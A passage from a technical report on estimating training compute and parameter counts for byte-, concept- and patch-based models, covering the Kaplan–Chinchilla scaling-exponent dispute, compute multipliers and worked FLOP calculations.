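|---|---|---|
| Network that runs once per R tokens | 6ND/R | too high by a factor of R |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | 6 × parameters used per token × D | too high, often by a large factor |
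| Layers applied k times in a row | 6NkD | too low by a factor of k |
| Output module sampled S times per step | up to 6NS × number of steps | too low by a factor of up to S |
| Input embedding table | almost none | too high |
| Frozen helper model, forward pass only | 2N × units processed | left out, or three times too high |
| Frozen module inside the training loop | 4N × units processed | left out, or 1.5 times too high |

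Mixture-of-experts models cause the largest errors. Their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with only the parameters in use and 6.0 × 10²⁵ with all of them, an 18-fold difference. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the model's design. This implies about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, so the lower figure is the right one.

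Counting only the parameters in use does not correct the compute estimate if the experts are in a module that runs at a different rate. *ConceptMoE* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) merged tokens into concepts inside a mixture-of-experts model and used the saved compute in three ways. The simplest was to use more experts for each concept. With two tokens per concept, the main network can use about twice as many parameters per step for the same compute per token. Multiplying this larger parameter count by 6 and by the number of tokens would then overestimate that network's compute by a factor of about two.

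Repeated layers cause the opposite error. In their second method, Huang and colleagues ran some of the middle layers more than once, which adds compute but no parameters. Their third method widened the main network and reduced the number of experts to keep total parameters constant. All three versions had the same total parameters as an ordinary model and, apart from attention, the same compute per token, so the total parameter count alone could not distinguish the designs.

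**Output modules** can also run several times per step. In the vector models of Shao and colleagues, for example, the training loss compares several samples from the output module. If that module held 10% of the parameters and training drew eight samples at each step, the model could need up to 1.7 times as much compute as the simple formula gives. Predicting further ahead also adds compute in an ordinary model. In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), the Intern-NCP team added one layer to a 16-layer model so that it also predicted the token after next. Training compute rose by 15.6%, while one more ordinary layer would have added only about 6%. Most of the difference probably came from using the large output head a second time.

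**Helper models** need a smaller multiplier once their own training is over. BLT's 100-million-parameter patching model reads every byte, but only in the forward pass. On 4.5 trillion bytes this takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 2% of what an 8-billion-parameter main network needs for a trillion patches. The frozen decoder in SONAR-LLM costs 4 FLOP per parameter, because training has to pass the error signal back through it but does not update it. A helper's own training is a separate cost, and developers differ on whether to include it. (A later section covers the legal rules.)

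For models that learn where their units end, the formula also requires the average unit size measured in practice. The two Dynamic Large Concept Models described earlier averaged 3.15 and 3.92 tokens per concept. If their layers have the standard 12d² parameters and the encoder and decoder are equally wide, the first model used about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to process a trillion tokens and the second used about 5.5 × 10²¹, excluding attention and vocabulary tables. This 12% difference is small compared with the error from applying 6ND to all 2.3 billion parameters, which gives 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

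### A worked example: NCP-ArchPreview

NCP-ArchPreview, released in September 2026, has 8.9 billion parameters. Its 16-layer encoder and 16-layer decoder process every token. Between them, an 8-layer concept module processes one vector for every four tokens, which is the average of the encoder's vectors for those tokens. Since the group size is fixed, the number of concepts is known exactly. (The next section covers how well the model performs.)

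The Intern-NCP team trained the model on 5.73 trillion tokens in the main stage. The formula 6ND gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP if N includes all the parameters. The team warns that this formula can be inaccurate when layers run at different rates, and instead multiplies the FLOP per token by the number of tokens.

Readers can repeat the count from the published dimensions. Each layer is 4,096 wide and has four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three other matrices of 4,096 × 11,008, totaling 202 million parameters. The vocabulary has 100,278 entries, so the input table and the output head have 411 million parameters each.

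| Part | Parameters | Units processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 6.48 billion | 5.73 trillion tokens | 2.23 × 10²³ |
| Concept module | 1.62 billion | 1.43 trillion concepts | 0.14 × 10²³ |
| Output head | 0.41 billion | 5.73 trillion tokens | 0.14 × 10²³ |
| Input table | 0.41 billion | 5.73 trillion tokens | almost none |
| Attention | none | – | 0.31 × 10²³ |
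| Total | 8.92 billion | – | 2.81 × 10²³ |

The attention figure assumes that every training sequence had the maximum length of 8,192 tokens. It accounts for the attention window of 4,096 tokens in three-quarters of the encoder and decoder layers. A second training stage of 100 billion tokens would add just under 2% to the total.

The result is only 9% below the simple estimate, for two reasons. The concept module holds 18% of the parameters, so running it a quarter as often saves relatively little. The simple formula's errors also partly cancel, because it overcounts the concept module and the input table but omits attention. Without attention, the total would be 2.5 × 10²³, or 18% below the simple estimate. The simple estimate would not be this close for a design such as BLT, where most of the parameters are in the part that runs less often.

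Even the detailed count depends on conventions. When comparing its model with ordinary ones, the team counts it as having 40 layers' worth of parameters but 34 layers' worth of compute, because eight layers running a quarter as often use about as much compute as two. Counting 34 layers and nothing else gives 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. In its scaling experiments, the team includes attention but excludes embedding parameters. Its published figures for FLOP per token match a recalculation from the models' dimensions to within 1%, but only if the recalculation also excludes the output head. By that method, the full model used 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

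Leaving out the head makes a 5% difference for the full model but a much larger one for small models. Including the head would add 65% to the compute per token of the narrowest model in the scaling experiments and 17% to that of the widest. The same kind of omission helped cause the best-known disagreement about scaling laws.

### Why two groups disagreed about model size

Researchers model the best model size N* for a given amount of compute C as a power law, N* ∝ C^a. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan's higher value, which favours larger models, influenced the design of GPT-3 and several models that followed.

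Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used a single schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model. A run measured well before the end of that schedule had a worse loss than a run of the same length with a schedule to match, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Later experiments suggest that this was only a small part of the explanation.

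Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to the way the groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary tables, both from model size and from compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The tables grow in proportion to a model's width, but the layers grow roughly with its cube if depth and width increase together. Pearce and Song therefore related the two counts as follows:

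total parameters = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

Here N excludes the embedding tables, and the constant comes from the Chinchilla models. By this formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside the tables has 5.7 million in total, and one with 1 billion has 1.05 billion. Leaving out the tables makes small models seem much smaller than they are and seem to need much less compute than they do, but it barely affects large models. This changes the slope of the fitted line, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does.

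To test the size of this effect, Pearce and Song used the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to generate artificial training curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, excluding embedding tables. Fitting those curves with Kaplan's way of counting gave an exponent of 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with a corrected set. With the corrected constants, the local exponent fell from 0.76 for extremely small models to 0.51 for very large ones, so the relationship was not a true power law.

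They also trained five real models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the tables. These models were tiny, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and a context of only 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, even a table 16 numbers wide has 0.8 million parameters, so the smallest model must have consisted almost entirely of its table. The experiment shows that the counting effect is real, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size in models anyone would use.

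Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They analysed over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, at roughly the compute Kaplan and colleagues used. They reproduced the older method, then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent after each change on two collections of web text.

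| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output head included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first fitted an exponent of 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size.

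Including the output head made the largest difference. Leaving it out undercounted the smallest model's parameters by 93.5% (0.33 million instead of 5.17 million) and the largest model's by 8.4%. The next change concerned warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues had used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models this was at least as long as the best total training run, so those models needed extra data to get past it. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had favoured this explanation. The last set of experiments used no decay and still gave an exponent close to 0.5.

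On these figures, the counting method explains 38% to 48% of the gap, and how the models were trained explains the rest. The shares might differ if the changes were made in another order. Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to counting, partly because they set out to explain 0.73 instead of 0.88. But Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.72 when they left the head out of the count for their tuned models and restored the long warmup. Counting alone therefore probably doesn't fully explain even the lower number.

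### Which counting errors matter

An error proportional to model size does little harm to a scaling fit, because it changes the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the published sizes of the Chinchilla models are between 3.6% and 15.2% higher than a standard formula gives for their dimensions. Changing the formula to include five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduces 44 of the 50 published values. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with the published sizes, the standard formula's sizes and the changed formula's sizes.

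An error of a fixed amount does more damage because it is a larger share of a small model than of a large one. The same work shifted every model's parameter count up or down by as much as 40 million, when the smallest model had 42 million. As a result, the exponent that relates loss to model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. If the exponent for data is about 0.37, as in the corrected fit, those two values give an a of 0.65 and 0.43. Leaving out vocabulary tables is an error of this kind, although the tables grow somewhat with the model.

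Porian and colleagues repeated their analysis with attention's operations counted, which increased the effective size of every model by between 10% and 21%. Because this increase was nearly proportional, the exponents hardly changed, but the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget rose by about 16 billion parameters.

Published counts of attention operations differ by a factor of two. Hoffmann and colleagues and DeepSeek both used double the figure derived above, probably because they did not account for each token attending only to earlier ones. Doubling the attention term for NCP-ArchPreview would raise its total from 2.8 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which happens to equal the simple estimate.

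*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, October 2026) is the clearest demonstration that counting matters. Saunders, Ren and He studied networks whose internal signals are either on or off, a design meant to save energy on special hardware. They trained models at four compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with a vocabulary of 50,277 entries. The input and output tables held between 15% and 67% of all parameters. They then fitted the same runs using three definitions of model size.

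| Parameters counted | Exponent a | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 0.748 | 25.1 to 4.7 |
| Layers and output head | 0.624 | 9.2 to 4.1 |
| Layers, output head and input table | 0.556 | 4.9 to 3.5 |

The exponent moved across most of the range between Kaplan's estimate and Hoffmann's, although the models, data sets and losses stayed the same. A different fitting method gave 0.745, 0.644 and 0.595, so the pattern does not depend on how the researchers found the best sizes. The ratios in the last column exaggerate the effect because Saunders and colleagues recalculated the number of tokens as C/(6N) for each definition, although each run had only one actual number of tokens. Using that number, the three ratios at the smallest budget would be about 15, 9 and 7.

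The individual exponents are uncertain. With all parameters counted, leaving out one budget at a time gave exponents from 0.53 to 0.62, and using only two budgets gave 0.45. Saunders and colleagues also trained one larger model at 10²⁰ FLOP and got a loss of 2.76, close to the predicted 2.74. This supports the loss forecast, but one model isn't enough to tell whether its size was the best for that budget.

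The best way to count parameters depends on what the count is for. An estimate of compute should include the output head and attention and leave out the input embedding table, because that reflects the arithmetic the model does. Researchers agree less on which count best predicts loss. Pearce and Song recommend total parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that models of different depths followed a single trend only when they excluded the embedding tables, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also reports a tighter fit that way. That work keeps the ratio of width to depth fixed, so it can use the smaller count for model size while including the output head in compute. This seems the most sensible approach, since the two purposes don't require the same count.

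Whether to count vocabulary tables matters even more when the input units differ. A model with 24 standard layers and a width of 1,024 has 302 million parameters in its layers. Two vocabulary tables of 128,000 entries, the size of Llama 3's, would add 262 million, while two tables for the 256 possible bytes would add 0.5 million. If researchers compared a byte model and a token model with equal total parameters, the byte model could have nearly twice as many parameters in its layers as the token model. Part of any difference in loss would then come from those extra layer parameters rather than the input unit.

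### What the gap does to a forecast

Suppose that the best model for 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens, and that a forecaster wants to know the best model for 10,000 times as much compute. The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent a | Best model size | Best amount of data | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 billion | 2.0 trillion | 20 |
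| 0.556 | 167 billion | 1.2 trillion | 7.1 |
| 0.624 | 313 billion | 640 billion | 2.0 |
| 0.73 | 832 billion | 240 billion | 0.3 |

The models in the first and last rows differ in size by a factor of 8.3. With the corrected constants that Pearce and Song used, the loss formula gives 1.95 nats per token for the first model and 1.99 for the last. Although these losses differ by only 0.04, a well-balanced model could reach 1.99 with about a quarter of the compute, so a developer who followed the higher exponent would waste roughly three-quarters of the compute budget.

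The error is larger for an outsider who estimates training compute from a model's size. If a new model has 100 times as many parameters as the old one and its developer allocated compute optimally, an exponent of 0.5 implies 10,000 times as much compute, while an exponent of 0.73 implies about 550 times as much, a factor of 18 lower.

Extrapolating the spiking models by the same four orders of magnitude shows why relying on a small-scale exponent is unsafe. At 10²³ FLOP, the best model would have close to 600 billion parameters if the exponent comes from counting only the layers, but about 110 billion if it comes from counting everything. Vocabulary tables would make up less than 1% of a model that large, so the two definitions should give nearly the same answer. The layers-only estimate is less plausible, because Pearce and Song's analysis implies that its exponent would fall towards 0.5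 as the tables become negligible. A forecaster using a published exponent should therefore check which parameters it covers and how large the vocabulary tables were in the models behind it.

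## Testing whether a new unit saves compute

A compute multiplier is how many times more compute a baseline needs to reach the same result as a new design. Published multipliers for patch and concept models go up to about 2. In the tests that control best for other differences, the saving in training compute is usually below 20%. Multipliers also change with scale, in either direction, so a forecaster cannot safely use a small experiment's multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP.

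### What to hold equal

Suppose a main network with N parameters runs once per T bytes and trains on B bytes of text. Leaving out attention and smaller modules, training takes about 6NB/T FLOP and running the model takes about 2N/T FLOP per byte. Doubling T halves both. The developer can keep this saving or use the saved compute for more text or a larger network, and each choice gives a different comparison.

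The baseline in the table is a network with 1 billion parameters and 4-byte units, trained on 60 billion bytes with 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each row compares it with a network that uses 8-byte units.

| Held equal | Parameters | Text | Training compute | Running cost per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and text | 1 billion | 60 billion bytes | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | half |
| Parameters and training compute | 1 billion | 120 billion bytes | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | half |
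| Text and training compute | 2 billion | 60 billion bytes | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | the same |
| Training compute only, at 60 bytes per parameter | 1.4 billion | 85 billion bytes | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 71% |

The first comparison favours short units, because the model with short units does twice as much arithmetic on the same text. The second gives the model with long units twice as much text, which helps most when a lack of data was limiting performance. The third gives that model twice the parameters, which helps most when both models train on far more text than is compute-optimal. This comparison doesn't account for the extra memory a larger network needs. Tests at equal text and equal inference compute also belong in the third row, since training normally takes about three times as much compute per byte as inference.

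The last comparison is the fairest for training compute, but it also takes the most compute to run, because researchers have to search for the best model size for each design.

The estimated saving also depends on which result researchers choose to match. Pagnoni and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter token model scored 79.1% on HellaSwag after a trillion tokens, and that Llama 3.1, trained on about 16 trillion, scored 80.7%. Their BLT model scored 80.6% with the same training compute as the first model. Extra data probably does little to raise HellaSwag scores at this level, so matching on this benchmark makes a 1.5-point gain look like a nearly 16-fold compute saving.

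### Byte-level models

Pagnoni and colleagues ran three kinds of test, keeping the average context equal in bytes.

In the first, they trained ordinary models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the amount of data that Meta's scaling law recommends. They paired each with a BLT model that had a main network of the same size and was trained on the same text. The BLT models matched or beat the ordinary ones in bits per byte. BLT with 8-byte patches was well behind a model using the Llama 2 tokenizer at 1 billion parameters, but it was ahead at 7 billion and needed nearly 50% less compute to run.

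The second test compared three 8-billion-parameter models with equal training compute. These are their scores in percent:

| Test | Llama 3 tokens | BLT, entropy patches | BLT, patches split at spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 77.6 | 79.6 | 75.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 53.3 | 52.1 | 49.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 80.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.4 | 54.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
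| HumanEval (programming) | 31.1 | 35.4 | 27.4 |
| Average | 60.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

The entropy-patch model scores 1.1 points higher than the token model, and more than half of that gap comes from HumanEval. It also used extra compute in these tests, because the researchers had lowered its entropy threshold after training. The result is good evidence that BLT can match a token model at equal training compute, but weak evidence that it does better. The model with patches split at spaces was trained on a third more text and still did worse than the token model on five of the seven tests, though it took less compute to run.

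The third test compared models that take the same amount of compute to run. At 2.1 × 10⁹ FLOP per byte, a developer can run a token model with 3.9 billion parameters, a BLT model with 5.2 billion parameters and 6-byte patches, or a BLT model with 6.6 billion parameters and 8-byte patches. The token model was better when training compute was small. BLT overtook it at about 1 trillion bytes of training text, 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount for the token model. For models about an eighth of that size, BLT overtook the token model at 3 times the optimal amount.

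BLT's advantage here depends on the limit on inference compute. Without that limit, a developer with a trillion bytes of text would train a larger token model. The finding matters for products with many users, but it is little help in forecasting training compute. It is also compatible with Limisiewicz and colleagues' finding that 4-byte patches beat 8-byte patches at the same inference compute, because those models were trained on only about 320 billion bytes, well short of the crossover.

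On some tasks, reading bytes helps far more than these averages suggest. On CUTE, a test of manipulating letters and words, BLT scored 54.1%, while the equally trained token model scored 27.5%. The token model was better at some word-level tasks, such as deleting a word (75.5% against 56.1%). A compute multiplier based on CUTE would be a poor predictor of one based on MMLU.

EvaByte, a byte-level model with 6.5 billion parameters released in 2025, reduced training data much more than it reduced compute. Its developers, at the University of Hong Kong and the company SambaNova, said that it rivalled leading open token models with a fifth of the training data. They trained it on 1.5 trillion bytes, or 330 to 420 billion Llama 3 tokens, depending on the share of code. Five times that is 1.6 to 2.1 trillion tokens, so the claim is about right for a rival trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Llama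 2 was.

But EvaByte runs its whole network once per byte. By the 6ND formula, its training took about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²². A fivefold saving in text is therefore about a 1.4-fold saving in compute. That figure also reflects differences in data quality and training methods, because other developers trained the rival models.

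### Vector and concept models

Shao and colleagues base the main claim of "Continuous Autoregressive Language Models" on a comparison of the smallest vector model with the smallest ordinary one. The vector model used 44% less training compute but scored lower on BrierLM, at 5.72 against 6.05.

Interpolating between the ordinary models gives an estimate of the training compute an ordinary model would need to match each vector model's score. The middle vector model scored 6.58 with 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute. An ordinary model would need about 9.0 × 10²⁰, which gives a multiplier of 1.2. The largest vector model scored 8.53 with 19.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary model would need almost exactly the same amount, so the saving in training compute disappeared at this size. The largest vector model still took less compute to run, by a factor of about 1.4. All these figures depend on BrierLM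 being a fair measure across the two designs, which is uncertain.

*Dynamic Large Concept Models* reports an average gain of 2.69 points over an ordinary model on 12 tests, but the scores in its results table give a gain of 1.01 points. The ordinary model's scores average 41.23, as printed, but the concept model's average 42.24, not the printed 43.92. The 12 differences listed beside the scores also average 1.01. The revised version of January 2026 still has the error, and the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference repeats the 2.69 figure. Both models scored close to chance on five of the tests, including MMLU. The average gain on the other seven is 0.90 points.

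The two versions also differ on inference compute. The claimed gain comes at matched FLOPs in the original abstract, but with about 34% fewer in the conference abstract. The published layer sizes fit the original abstract. The concept model has 16 layers that run on every token and 16 layers of twice the width that run about a quarter as often. Together they need about as much arithmetic per token as the baseline's 32 layers.

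Qu and colleagues' baseline has 1.3 billion parameters and their concept model has 2.3 billion, although they call the baseline parameter-matched. Text and compute were roughly equal, so this test belongs in the third row of the first table. Their scaling law predicts a compute multiplier of about 1.4, but they fitted it to models with at most 833 million parameters.

Huang and colleagues, who developed ConceptMoE, object that tests like this cannot separate the benefit of merging tokens from the benefit of extra parameters. ConceptMoE avoids this problem by using the saved compute to activate more of its existing experts. With total parameters and compute per token (excluding attention) both fixed, it scored 0.9 points higher on average in language pretraining.

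The 0.9-point gain is the best evidence that merging tokens helps by itself, but it is small. The control isn't perfect, because the merged model uses more of its parameters at each step of the main network. Converting the gain into a compute multiplier would also require knowing how much extra compute the baseline needs to match it.

### One model, several multipliers

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* compares an 8.9-billion-parameter concept model with OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model from the Allen Institute for AI, and with several smaller or specially trained baselines. The comparisons give very different multipliers. The figures of 1.83, 1.18 and 1.1 were calculated from the published results.

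| Comparison | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Tokens needed to reach OLMo-3-7B's final loss, main training stage | 1.95 |
| The same comparison in compute | 1.83 |
| Tokens needed, second training stage | 1.51 |
| Best models at equal compute, 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.74 |
| Ordinary model with as many layers, 200 billion tokens | at most 1.18 |
| Ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with the same added connections | about 1.1 |

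NCP-ArchPreview reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51.3% of the 5.73 trillion tokens, a multiplier of 1.95 if measured in tokens. It uses about 34/32 as much compute per token as OLMo-3-7B, so the multiplier in compute is about 1.83.

A run this long can easily inflate token multipliers. OLMo-3-7B trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, a point where more data lowers the loss very little, so any other improvement looks like a large saving in tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula that Pearce and Song used, enlarging an ordinary model from 7.3 to 8.9 billion parameters would let it reach the smaller model's final loss with about 52% of the tokens, a multiplier of 1.9 from size alone.

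Size cannot be the whole explanation, however, because NCP-ArchPreview ended 0.091 below OLMo-3-7B in loss per token and, by the formula, its extra parameters account for only 0.012 of that. It also reached the target loss halfway through its learning-rate schedule, before the final decay that usually lowers loss further, so 1.95 may understate the difference between the two runs. But the runs differ in more than the input unit. The Intern-NCP team added connections that let each layer draw on the outputs of many earlier layers. It also used the Muon optimizer, while OLMo-3-7B appears to have used the older AdamW.

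In the ablation experiments, the team removed some of these differences by training several models on 200 billion tokens with the same recipe. The full concept model came close to the loss of an ordinary 40-layer model while using 85% (34/40) of its compute. It did not quite match that loss, so the multiplier is slightly below 40/34, or about 1.18.

In the last comparison, the ordinary model had the added connections too. With nearly equal compute, about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the concept model's average loss was only 0.0098 lower. In the team's scaling experiments, doubling compute from 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP lowered the loss by 0.088. At that rate, using about 8% more compute would lower the loss by 0.0098. The percentage is probably somewhat higher at the larger budget, where loss falls more slowly. The added connections alone lowered the loss of a 1-billion-parameter concept model by 0.0323,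 for 0.05% more compute. An ordinary model can use these connections, so a forecaster should not credit their benefit to the longer unit.

Multipliers based on benchmark scores vary even more widely. The concept model's average over 26 tests passed OLMo-3-7B's final average between 600,000 and 700,000 training steps, out of more than 1.3 million, which is close to the token multiplier of 1.95. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it passed OLMo-3-7B's final score before 300,000 steps, a multiplier above 4. On HellaSwag, the two models finished level. On SQuAD, a reading test, the concept model's final loss was worse, at 0.151 bits per byte against 0.140. Its lead in the overall average shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59 after the second training stage.

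### Whether multipliers stay constant

Suppose that each design's loss follows L = E + A/Cᵃ, with the same floor E for both. Setting the two losses equal gives the multiplier of the new design at compute C:

m = (A_base / A_new)^(1/a_base) · C^(a_new/a_base − 1)

The multiplier is constant only if the two exponents are equal. If they are 0.20 for the baseline and 0.21 for the new design, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.5 between 2 × 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Few experiments can measure exponents precisely enough to detect a difference this small.

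*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz and colleagues) reports losses from which the change can be measured directly. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best character-level model had a loss of 1.0519 bits per byte. Models with the ordinary Llama 3 tokenizer had losses of 1.0635 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 1.0214 at 2 × 10¹⁹. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale, they would reach 1.0519 at 1.2 × 10¹⁹, so the character-level model needed 8.3 times as much compute. The table gives this penalty for three designs, where 1 means that the design is as efficient as ordinary tokens.

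| Compute of the tested model (FLOP) | Character-level tokens | BLT, 1-byte patches | BLT, 4-byte patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹⁹ | outside the range | 4.8 | 1.57 |
| 10²⁰ | 8.3 | 4.5 | 1.37 |
| 2 × 10²⁰ | 8.3 | 4.0 | 1.22 |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.14 |
| 10²¹ | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.08 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.02 |

The character-level penalty falls from about 8 to about 6 in a single step. Noise seems to have contributed to that step, because character-level loss fell fastest in the middle of the compute range, which would not happen on a smooth curve. The loss fell by 0.039 when compute doubled from 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by 0.043 per doubling from there to 5 × 10²⁰, and by 0.030 in the next doubling. If one of those losses is off by a few thousandths of a bit, the penalty could have been falling gradually, or it could have settled near 6.

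The two BLT columns are smoother. At the largest budget, a model that processes one byte per step in one design needs 2.6 times as much compute as a model that uses ordinary tokens, and a model that processes one character per step in the other design needs 6.1 times as much. Bytes and characters are almost the same length in English text, so much of the character-level model's extra compute must come from the rest of its design, including its large vocabulary.

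The 4-byte column also seems to conflict with the finding by Pagnoni and colleagues that BLT performs as well as token-based models from 1 billion parameters upwards. One likely reason is that Limisiewicz and colleagues left out BLT's stored vectors for short byte sequences, because these sequences could be longer than a patch.

It is less clear why the penalty shrinks. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute BLT's improvement with scale partly to its encoder and decoder, which take a smaller share of the compute in larger models. That does not explain the table, because the same change should have helped ordinary token models at least as much. Between models with 13 and 25 layers, the share of compute outside the main network fell from 37% to 21% for BLT with 4-byte patches and from 31% to 11% for token models.

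Without a known cause, there is no good basis for choosing how to extrapolate. The next table projects each penalty to 10²⁵ FLOP both by holding it at its value at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and by continuing its average trend since 10²⁰ FLOP as a power law.

| Design | Penalty stays constant | Trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level tokens | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| BLT, 1-byte patches | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| BLT, 4-byte patches | 1.0 | 0.4 |

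The values below 1 would mean that BLT needs about half the compute of ordinary tokens, or less. This is doubtful for 1-byte patches, because the patch-based scaling law of Limisiewicz and colleagues still gives them a slightly higher loss at 10²⁵ FLOP than patches as long as Llama 3 tokens. For 4-byte patches, these measurements are consistent with anything from no saving to a 2.3-fold saving. The latest value is uncertain, since an error of 0.002 bits per byte at the largest budget changes the penalty by about 8%.

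Other designs may save less compute as they scale. The saving from Shao and colleagues' vector models shrank as the models grew. NCP-ArchPreview's multiplier fell from 1.74 in experiments of up to 10²⁰ FLOP to at most 1.18 in the 200-billion-token comparison, which used nearly 10²² FLOP. Scale could explain that drop, but the baselines may also have had different training recipes.

The choice of extrapolation can therefore matter more than the measured saving for a forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP. It changes the character-level estimate by a factor of 2.3, more than any of the multipliers reported for NCP-ArchPreview's training loss. A forecaster who uses a multiplier measured at 10²¹ FLOP should give a range that includes no saving, unless the researchers measured the multiplier at several compute budgets and found it stable.

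## Image patches, sound frames and DNA letters

Bytes work fairly well as a common unit for text in one language, but images, sound and DNA have no equivalent. The size of an image or sound file depends heavily on resolution and compression, and most of its bytes record details that matter little for the task. Developers therefore count whatever unit their model processes. Forecasters who convert these units into text tokens can change their estimate of usable training data by a factor of ten, and their estimate of the training compute that data would support by a factor of over 100.

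### Cutting an image into patches

Most image models split a picture into square patches and treat each one as a token. If the picture is h pixels high and w pixels wide, and each patch is p pixels on a side,

tokens = (h/p) × (w/p)

A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens when the patch side p is 16 pixels, 784 at p = 8, and 50,176 at p = 1, where every pixel is a token.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, trained image classifiers at each of these sizes on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For the longest sequences they used Adventurer, a design whose compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens. These are the results for a model with about 100 million parameters:

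| Patch side (pixels) | Tokens per image | Accuracy | GPU hours per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 82.6% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 784 | 83.9% | 1.76 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 84.3% | 6.86 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 84.5% | 27.45 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 84.6% | 115.08 |

Accuracy rose each time the patch side was halved, by 1.3 points the first time but only 0.1 the last, which took about four times the computing time. An ordinary transformer of similar size would need an estimated 968 GPU hours per pass at one pixel per token, because the computation required for attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

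Smaller patches give the model finer detail, but they also give it more steps for processing the image. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues kept the 16-pixel patches and lengthened the sequence from 196 to 12,544 tokens by interpolating between existing tokens. This raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 points for smaller patches, so extra tokens helped mainly when they added new detail.

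The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much detail the model received. A 448-pixel image with 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel image with 8-pixel patches both give 784 tokens, but the model given the larger images scored 0.4 points higher. The average ImageNet picture is about 490 by 430 pixels, so shrinking it to 224 pixels discards detail before the image reaches the model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller patches reliably improve performance, but they did not hold compute fixed, so this is a different kind of result from the byte-based law for text. Their smaller models allow a rough comparison that takes compute into account. A model with 12 million parameters and 4-pixel patches does about twice as much arithmetic per image as one with 99 million parameters and 16-pixel patches. The small model with small patches was better on 128-pixel images (80.4% against 79.0%)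 but worse on 224-pixel images (81.3% against 82.6%), despite using more compute. There is probably no single best patch size in pixels, even for one task.

Single pixels are also impractical as tokens for many uses. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that training on tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens per image is difficult.

### Why file size is a poor common unit

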